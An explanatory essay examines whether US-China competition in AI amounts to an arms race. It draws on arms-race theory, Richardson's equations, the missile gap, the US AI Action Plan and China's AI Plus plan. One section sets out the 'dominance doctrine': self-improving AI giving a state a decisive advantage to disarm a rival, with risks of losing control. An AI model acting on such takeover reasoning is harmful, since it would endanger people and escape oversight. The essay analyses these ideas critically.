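# Is the US-China competition in AI an arms race?

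## What an arms race is and how to recognise one

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and their companies, governments and armed forces compete over it. American officials, companies and newspapers often call that competition an arms race. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". A year earlier, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a Democratic debate that the United States might already be losing the AI arms race. His evidence was Beijing's access to data and its investment in research, neither of which is a weapon (Foreign Policy, 2019).

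An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power quickly, each in response to the other. Calling the AI competition an arms race therefore implies that each country's effort depends on the other's. If that is true, restraint by one country might slow both. Restraint would have much less effect on the other country if American and Chinese companies are mostly competing for customers, or if each government wants AI for its own reasons.

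### Definitions

Scholars of international relations usually start from the definition by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The word "competitive" excludes cases where a government buys weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a force of a certain size whatever its neighbours do. Huntington therefore did not count the large expansion of the United States navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently made without reference to any other power.

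In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray added speed to the definition of an arms race. In his version, which *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (Craig and Valeriano, 2016) adopts, the parties see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their armaments "at a rapid rate", and shape their forces around what the others have done and may do next. Because improvement counts, the definition covers races in which weapons keep getting better while their numbers hardly change. Any arms race in AI would be largely of this kind.

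Gray later became much more doubtful, and in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) suggested that theorists had made so little progress because the concept is "mainly metaphor". American analysts had pictured the two superpowers as swordsmen, each parrying the other's thrusts. But a five-year planning cycle and a good deal of bureaucratic inertia shaped Soviet weapons programmes, and Moscow responded more to the overall level of American defence effort than to particular American weapons. Yet in the same essay Gray wrote that there was undoubtedly an arms race, in which the Soviet Union was running and the United States had chosen to jog. This is probably the right reading of the evidence, because two states can be racing even though neither matches the other weapon for weapon.

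Whether a competition is an arms race is a separate question from whether racing is a mistake. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argued that a state should arm if a build-up is the best way to protect itself and its other vital interests, even at the risk of war. Races are dangerous when a state's build-up fits its situation badly and leaves it less secure than before. So someone can think that the United States and China are in an arms race and also think that the United States should compete in it.

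### Four tests

Four tests follow from these definitions, and a competition that passes all of them is an arms race in the full sense.

- Reaction: each side acts because of the other.
- Arms: what each side builds is for military use.
- Pace: the build-up is faster than domestic or commercial motives explain.
- Relative aims: each side wants to be ahead, not merely well equipped.

Gray's account of the Soviet Union shows why the first criterion must be applied carefully. A planned economy may respond to a rival's move years later, through a larger total budget, so the absence of a matching programme is only weak evidence that it isn't responding. It is just as easy to see a response where there is none, since politicians who want money for a project at home have a strong incentive to say that the rival made it necessary.

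Researchers have tried to use numerical thresholds to define a rapid build-up. Under one common rule, described by Craig and Valeriano, a build-up is rapid if a state's military spending or personnel grows by 8% in each of three consecutive years. The 8% threshold is a convention, and it works best for things that have a price and a long record of growth to compare against.

Aims are the hardest to observe. Huntington distinguished absolute goals (a fixed level of arms, whatever others have) from relative ones (a level set by what the rival has), and noted that a state can hold both at once. Britain based its number of battleships on how many other countries had, but its number of cruisers on the needs of its empire. If every state had only absolute goals, arms races could not happen. Huntington also thought that a government that announces an absolute goal is often hiding a relative one,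 from its rival or from itself. A national plan that never mentions the other country is therefore weak evidence that its drafters were not thinking of it.

These tests help distinguish an arms race from some things that resemble it. In a commercial technology race, companies watch one another closely, move fast and badly want to be first, but they build for paying customers, so the competition fails the arms test while passing most of the others. Ordinary military modernisation is nearly the reverse. An army that replaces worn-out radios with better ones is buying military equipment, but at a normal pace and perhaps with no particular enemy in mind.

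A race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people), is harder to classify. It involves relative aims for those who believe that the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, though critics object that AI has no finish line. Whether it involves arms depends on what the winner would do with AGI, so people who agree about the present facts may still disagree about whether to call it an arms race.

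### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other. The standard explanation, from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that many of the means by which a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. For example, a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also raid a neighbour's coast.

Jervis's main example is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey concluded that the German fleet threatened Britain but the British fleet did not threaten Germany. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but it also had colonies and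 overseas trade that the Royal Navy could threaten in any quarrel, whether or not Britain intended to.

The same article gives a smaller example of this reasoning within a government. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain if it alone built, and be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up in the same position as before. The author concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention a fourth possibility, that neither country would build a railway.

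A rival's build-up can raise suspicion even without paranoia. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race between states that are unsure of each other's intentions, and showed that escalation rationally provokes fear even when neither side is psychologically biased. An expansionist state would also arm, so arming is some evidence of expansionism.

How a government should respond to an arms race depends on what kind of rival it has. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's own military advantages and communicating resolve. With an insecure state, the same measures can make matters worse by feeding the fear that led it to arm. Much of the American argument about China is over which kind of state it is, and data on AI models will not settle that question.

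### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who first became known for his work on weather forecasting, wrote the process of action and reaction as a pair of equations. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first country's level of arms (or its spending on them), y is the second country's, and t is time, so dx/dt is how fast the first country's arms are growing. The letters k and l stand for how strongly the first and second countries respond to each other's arms; Richardson thought of both as fear. The letters a and b stand for how strongly each country's existing arms hold back further growth, through the cost and fatigue of keeping them up. The letters g and h stand for whatever would push each country to arm even if its rival had no arms, such as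 an old grievance or an ambition. They can be negative if the two countries are on good terms.

Suppose the two countries have the same k, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, and both start from zero. Their arms then stay equal, so y = x and the first equation becomes dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 10. When k is less than 1, each country's arms level off at x = 10/(1 − k), where the right-hand side is zero.

With k = 0, so that neither country cares what the other has, each settles at 10. With k = 0.5 each settles at 20, and half of what it owns is there only because of the other. With k = 0.9 the level is 100, and reaction accounts for nine-tenths of it. At k = 1 the formula breaks down, because fear now cancels the brake exactly and both countries add 10 in every period for ever. If k exceeds 1 there is no limit either, and the growth keeps getting faster. (For two countries that are not identical, the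 levels settle only if a times b is greater than k times l.)

So a fairly small change in fear, from 0.5 to 0.9, multiplies the final level by five, and another small change removes the ceiling. It is also very hard to tell from a rivalry's early growth whether it will level off. After one period, the countries with k = 0.9 have reached about 9.5 each and those with k = 1.1 about 10.5. After ten periods, the figures are 63 and 172.

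Richardson tested the equations on the alliances that faced each other in Europe before 1914, treating each bloc as a single nation. Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify exactly what the variables refer to. This has let people use the model in many contexts, but they have to decide what the variables mean before they can estimate or test it. That is especially hard for AI, because x might be defence spending, chips, soldiers trained to use the software, or the quality of the best model, and these need not rise or fall together.

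### The missile gap

Real governments respond to the arms they believe a rival has, whereas in the equations they respond to what it actually has. Those beliefs can be badly wrong, as American beliefs about Soviet missiles were between 1957 and 1961.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles ready for use by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting of mass production. American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the country and found no large deployment, which made President Eisenhower sceptical. But the planes could not cover enough territory to rule one out, and Eisenhower could not discuss the secret flights in public. In his 1960 presidential campaign,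 John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting a "missile gap" open up.

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. That August, the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers able to reach the United States to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at about four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, and more missiles at sea on Polaris submarines, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

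In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines than previously planned, although his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that there was no missile gap. The programme grew over the following years to 41 submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce an American one. The Soviet Union, now far behind, responded with a large build-up of its own and drew level in intercontinental missiles around 1970.

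Huntington regarded information about the rival as a precondition for an arms race, since a government that knows nothing has nothing to react to. The information does not have to be right, though. Huntington describes how the British government ordered four extra Dreadnought-type battleships in 1909 because it suspected that Germany was secretly building more warships than it had announced. It later found that its fears were groundless. In 1956 exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the Air Force an additional $900 million. Huntington also noticed that politicians and government agencies tend to believe whichever estimate supports the policy they already favour.

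### The case against the label

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, *Texas National Security Review*, 2021) is the best-known argument that military AI is not an arms race. It uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires "abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations at the same time. Military competition between the nations, not domestic forces, must cause this growth. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies.

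Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable and interdependent powers, but he judged US defence spending on AI far too small for an arms race. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 to 25%. The best available estimate of US defence spending on AI was $5 billion for research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so including it would only make the word "arms" less apt.

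Scharre's conclusion was reasonable for 2021, but the figure supports it less well than it seems to. A share of the budget is not a rate of growth: a programme could double every year for several years and still be a tiny part of the total. Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole, and for AI alone to push a $700 billion budget up by 10%, spending on AI would have had to rise by $70 billion in one year, which is fourteen times what it was. Hardly any new technology could pass. Huntington had observed, moreover, that arms races usually concentrate on a single type of force. While Germany raced Britain at sea in the 1900s, the cost of the fleet prevented any substantial increase in the German army, so Germany's total military spending would have understated the race. The better question is how fast the AI part is growing on each side, and Scharre had one year's figure for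 one country. (The Pentagon's spending on AI has risen since.)

Scharre's article describes the competition as a security dilemma with two particular dangers. One is that militaries automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed, until people can no longer control or stop a war. The other is that the belief in a race leads them to field systems before testing them properly. Scharre gives an example from outside AI, the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. If militaries cut testing to meet deadlines, officials who talk of an arms race can do harm even when there isn't one, and Scharre advises them to stop.

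More recent writers have been more willing to use the term. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say that arms race dynamics in military AI are "already observable". They point to the spread of battlefield-tested AI capabilities and the exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is evidence that states are learning from current wars and from each other. It is relevant to whether states are reacting to one another and whether the competition involves arms, but it does not show the abnormal pace that Scharre thought was missing.

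### What anyone can count

One reply to Scharre is that the spending test can't be applied, because nobody can count AI the way they counted ships or missiles. Scharre concedes much of this and calls the budget estimates crude. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, thinks the same difficulty is a reason to drop the phrase "arms race". He argues that in past races, counting battleships or bombs at least indicated who was ahead. For AI, there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter strategically, that people can support any story by choosing the right ones. Lewis adds that AI is a software tool and that private firms build it mainly for profit.

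But if no one can measure the build-up, no one can rule out an arms race either, and the missile gap suggests that poor information may make a race worse. Craig and Valeriano faced the same problem with cyber weapons, which are also software and also secret, so they measured effort instead, using budgets and staff. The budget of US Cyber Command rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total US defence spending fell. Iran's spending on cyber security rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. They concluded that the US and Iran had been in a cyber arms race. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a few years of data, especially since Cyber Command was brand new in 2010 and new organisations tend to grow fast whatever their rivals do. Even so, a similar method is possible for AI.

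People who compare American and Chinese AI mostly compare models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Analysts often measure how far China is behind the frontier by the capability gap, the number of months between an American model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it.

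They also compare training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This is perhaps the closest thing in AI to a ship's tonnage. It depends on chips, physical objects that a government can count and refuse to sell. But it doesn't show what a model is for, and a clever developer can get a better model out of the same amount.

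Two features of AI had no good counterpart in the Anglo-German battleship race. First, some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone, including the other side's armed forces, can download, run and modify. Second, a developer that is behind can improve its model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

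## America's AI Action Plan and the case made for a race

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), also titled "Winning the Race", is the US government's fullest official statement of the race idea. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then President Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed the introduction and began it by stating that the country is racing for "global dominance" in AI. They write that the nation with the biggest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily, so the United States must win this race as it won the space race.

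An ecosystem here means roughly the chips, models, applications and standards that other countries might buy and build on. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The prize it describes is mostly a share of the world market and the power to set its rules, with military advantage as one of the benefits. The *AI Action Plan* page on the government's website repeats the plan's opening lines almost word for word, but has "security benefits" where the plan has "military benefits".

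Most of the plan is industrial policy. Two of its thirty headings deal mainly with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under these, the Department of Defense is to set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, list which of its own work to automate, and arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. The government is also to write standards for data centres that can withstand attack by the most capable states. Three more headings concern export controls, mainly on chips and the machines that make them. Much of the rest would make sense even for a country without a rival, such as quicker permits for data centres, a bigger electricity grid, apprenticeships for electricians, better scientific datasets, and help for courts dealing with faked evidence.

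Of the four tests, the plan most clearly meets the one for relative aims. A quotation from Trump at the front calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which one country can have only if the others lack it. The plan also shows some reaction, because it requires the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly. That instruction is close to what Richardson's k stands for. Pace is harder to judge, because the plan tries to speed up AI mainly by removing rules from private companies, which were already building fast for profit.

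The Trump administration had made dominance in AI its goal before it drafted the plan. An executive order of January 2025 called for America to retain its dominance in AI, and the administration then invited public comments. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the invitation, which asked what was needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". The question took the goal for granted, and it drew more than 10,000 replies. The word partly reflects the administration's usual language, as it also set up a National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025.

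### How the language changed

Talk of an AI race is older than this administration. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep pace with it. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

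At first the race was about technological leadership in general. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would dominate permanently. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had attributed the same kind of programme to China in his briefing seven years earlier.

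The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning again. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Trump has been less specific. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his September 2026 statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States leads China and everyone else.

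People in Washington who agree that there is a race can still want opposite policies. Anthropic, which expects very powerful AI soon, has argued for keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

### The argument for racing

The best case for racing depends on AI that improves itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research. From then on, the country with the better AI also improves its AI faster, so its lead grows. It uses that lead to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate or missile defences that can stop a nuclear strike. Eventually it can disarm the rival with little loss to itself and shut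 down the rival's AI programme by force or threat. This position is called a decisive strategic advantage.

Whether a lead grows depends on how progress speeds up. Suppose AI capability, measured on some agreed scale, doubles every six months in both countries, and one country is three months ahead. The leader's AI will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, and the follower will reach each level three months later.

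Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three, and so on. After a little over 23 months, the leader has doubled five times and reached 32 times its starting level, while the follower, three months behind, has doubled only twice. Something would eventually stop this growth, and the follower, if left alone, would go through the same growth three months later. The argument therefore holds only if the leader does something within those three months that the follower cannot undo.

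Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He also treated the danger of AI as a reason to be ahead. If researchers found in the middle of the explosion that they could not reliably control what they were building, a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by spending some months on safety and still finish first, while a country level with its rival could not stop without falling behind. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules on safety and against the spread of superintelligence.

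Another argument for speed is that slowing AI down might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge in *Against racing to AGI* that research on alignment (making AI systems act as their designers and users intend) may depend on having more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work.

The plan to use a lead for safety work works only if somebody decides to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has said it wants dominance and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is slightly unfair to the Action Plan, which acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends research on understanding and controlling them. But funding research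 is much easier than pausing for six months while a rival catches up, and the Action Plan doesn't commit anyone to such a pause.

Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear-armed state without unacceptable consequences. Rendall and colleagues call this "a tall order". They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner wanted to protect against totalitarian rule from abroad, could equally empower a dictator at home.

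Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing as a table of payoffs, which they then reject. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway used the same reasoning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes accidents, war and loss of control more likely, and that these would hurt the winner too, so the 4 and the 2 are too high. They also think a country can influence whether its rival races, which the table leaves out.

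### Finish lines, leaks and network effects

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a different case against the idea. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but is like a lead in any other competitive industry and doesn't justify abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis. They give three main arguments.

One objection to calling the competition a race is that a race needs a finish line, as landing people on the Moon was for the space race, and AI has none. A country that leads in AI one year has to stay ahead the next, and the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.

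This is a good objection to the space-race comparison, but it does little to weaken the term "arms race". The Anglo-German naval race had no finish line either, and neither Huntington nor Gray required one. The objection also wouldn't trouble believers in the dominance doctrine, who agree that winning means being able to disarm the loser. But it is fair to ask officials who promise to "win" whether they mean this too, since few of them have told the public.

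Arbel and Tokson's second argument is that knowledge leaks, so that a leader pulls its followers along. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods to itself, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own, R1. Other channels include open-weight models, distillation and spying. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a figure that fits this account: the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. (Gaps in test scores also shrink when both sides approach the top of the test, so the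 figure probably overstates the catching up.)

Arbel and Tokson say that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips. They attribute these long leads to the need for factories, enormous investment and know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work. AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, products that anyone can query, and researchers who change jobs.

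But AI depends on lithography. Frontier models run on chips that manufacturers make with lithography machines, so a Chinese company may know exactly how an American model works and still lack the hardware to train its equal. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. That may be true, but better algorithms also make each chip more useful, so having more chips is still an advantage. The leak argument is strong for ideas but much weaker for computing power, which is why the Action Plan's export controls target chips and chipmaking equipment. Stealth shows that a lead can last for decades without being decisive, since it has given the United States a military advantage but has not stopped others from competing with it.

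Leaks also complicate the reaction test. If Chinese developers learn what works from leaked American work, their progress will closely follow American progress even if nobody in Beijing is acting out of fear, and to an outside observer this will look much the same as racing.

The third argument concerns the market. Some products, such as telephones and social networks, become more useful as more people use them, and these network effects can keep an early leader on top. AI models have few of them. Users switch to whatever is cheaper or better, and the leading companies change places every few months. Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments. But their evidence is about models, not the ecosystems the Action Plan is concerned with. A ministry that has built its data centres and trained its staff around one country's chips and software will find it harder to switch than a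 chatbot user will. Even so, this would be the kind of advantage a successful exporter has, which hardly justifies emergency measures.

All three arguments are weaker if AI can improve itself very quickly. A four-month delay is short in an ordinary industry, but in the second numerical example above it is longer than the leader's entire final surge. Arbel and Tokson answer that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that each further gain in model performance has needed a multiple of the previous computing power. They expect the real limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They say that only exponential growth would make a lead durable. The first example shows that even steady exponential growth would not be enough, which strengthens their case.

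Their evidence on diminishing returns comes mostly from a period when people did the research, so it cannot settle what happens when AI does it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, have arguably arrived, since AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI. But the case for racing also depends on a few months' lead in software giving a country the ability to disarm a nuclear power before that power catches up or strikes first. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt by cyberattack. Weapons and factories also take time to build, however good the designs. A decisive advantage is possible, but the step from a software lead to disarming a nuclear power is the weakest part of the case for it.

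### Who promotes the race, and whether that matters

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in a paper of that name, first circulated in 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Like Aschenbrenner, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. The two disagree about whether Beijing is trying to achieve this.

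*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 follow-up by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors have used the story of a race. The article in Transformer, which draws on that research, gives many examples. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety testing of powerful models, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, largely in energy, chips and data centres.

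The most ambitious law proposed in response to the race was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade-association leader who called it "important in the race against China". They also quote advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand. Congress did not enact the moratorium. In July 2025, the Action Plan proposed a milder version, in which federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding but should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

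Abiri points out that even a real race would not by itself justify such measures. They make sense only if a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down significantly, and the gain in security outweighs the dangers of going without rules.

Two studies look at the rhetoric more systematically. *Mainframes*, from CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that described AI as a competition between countries or companies. It sorted the passages by whether they were meant to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the framing itself. The number of articles that used the framing grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most uses were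 explanatory. In the United States, the people who most often used the framing to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

The study can't show that those people were wrong, or that they changed anyone's mind. Its category is also broad enough to include a "battle for talent" between two companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, offers better evidence of influence. In those hearings, industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI with American values and competition with other countries, and several senators then made the same link.

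Some of the people who say there is a race stand to gain from it. That is a reason to check their claims and give their word alone less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. British arms manufacturers made money from a real naval race with Germany, while the US Air Force stood to gain from a missile gap that didn't exist. People with a financial interest can also be sincere, since someone who expects enormous demand for chips and electricity would naturally invest in both.

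Not everyone who believes in the race sells AI. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has no product to promote. He sees danger in two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson 2026). The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the article itself names among the influences on Biden-era policy towards China.

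The claim that China is racing to AGI would be settled by evidence that doesn't come from any of these people, namely Chinese plans, budgets and projects. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chips.

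### How a false belief could start a race

A mistaken belief in a race can become true if enough people act on it. Suppose the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table are changed to allow for the dangers of racing, so that mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each country, but racing alone is now worth 2, racing together 1, and being left behind 0. Both governments would then prefer that neither raced, and each would do best to hold back if the other did, but it would still do best to race if the other raced. With these numbers, each government should race if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be racing.

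Each side's beliefs about the other now decide the outcome. If Washington wrongly puts the chance at 70%, it speeds up, restricts exports and announces that it seeks dominance. Beijing cannot tell whether fear or ambition is behind these moves. Its own estimate rises past one half, so it speeds up too, which gives Washington the evidence it lacked at the start. The missile gap went roughly this way. An imaginary Soviet lead contributed to an American build-up, and a real Soviet build-up followed.

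Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied this reasoning to AI a year before the Action Plan. American companies address their warnings to Washington, but Chinese leaders can read them too. If those leaders accept that the country left behind will be permanently subordinate, they have good reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop everyone's progress by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but objects to telling China that it faces subjugation when the evidence in 2024 suggested it was about a year behind and not fully committed.

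There is little direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese policy. The best example in Transformer comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the sort of effect the theory predicts, in which people who favor caution lose a domestic argument because of something the rival country said.

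American policy probably matters more than American rhetoric. Chip controls would worry Beijing whatever American officials called them, and a Chinese government that wanted AI for its own economic reasons would invest heavily even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. The order of events helps to separate these explanations. The self-fulfilling account gains support if China turned towards AGI or military advantage only after the American restrictions and speeches. If China set those goals earlier, the Americans who warned of a race were describing something that already existed.

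## China's AI Plus plan and what Beijing is trying to achieve

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, a month after the American Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang had introduced the slogan in March 2024, so the idea did not begin as a reply to the American plan. The Chinese plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), instructs provinces and ministries to use AI in nearly every part of the economy and society.

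Under the AI Plus plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an age of "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The plan does not explain what the 70% is a percentage of. Its smart devices include phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables, so China could get much closer to the target simply because people replace their old phones.

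The plan names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Most of the plan lists uses of AI in these fields, such as crop breeding, virtual teachers, medical diagnosis, companionship for the elderly and monitoring of air and water. To make these uses possible, it also supports better AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source software, and encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work.

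The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, the United States or the armed forces. One line calls for using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", but the surrounding text is about policing, workplace accidents and natural disasters. On the arms test, AI Plus therefore looks less like part of an arms race than the US Action Plan, which includes instructions to the Department of Defense. But this is weak evidence of what China intends for its military, because Beijing sets out its military plans elsewhere. The defence publisher Janes reports that the five-year plan of March 2026 gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare.

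Ministries have begun to carry out AI Plus. China's planning and energy agencies issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), and the Ministry of Education issued the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) for schools. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* include a plan to select 1,000 companies as models for others.

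### The 2017 plan and the five-year plan

The State Council's 2017 AI plan was more openly about China's global rank. It called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and included a section on cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

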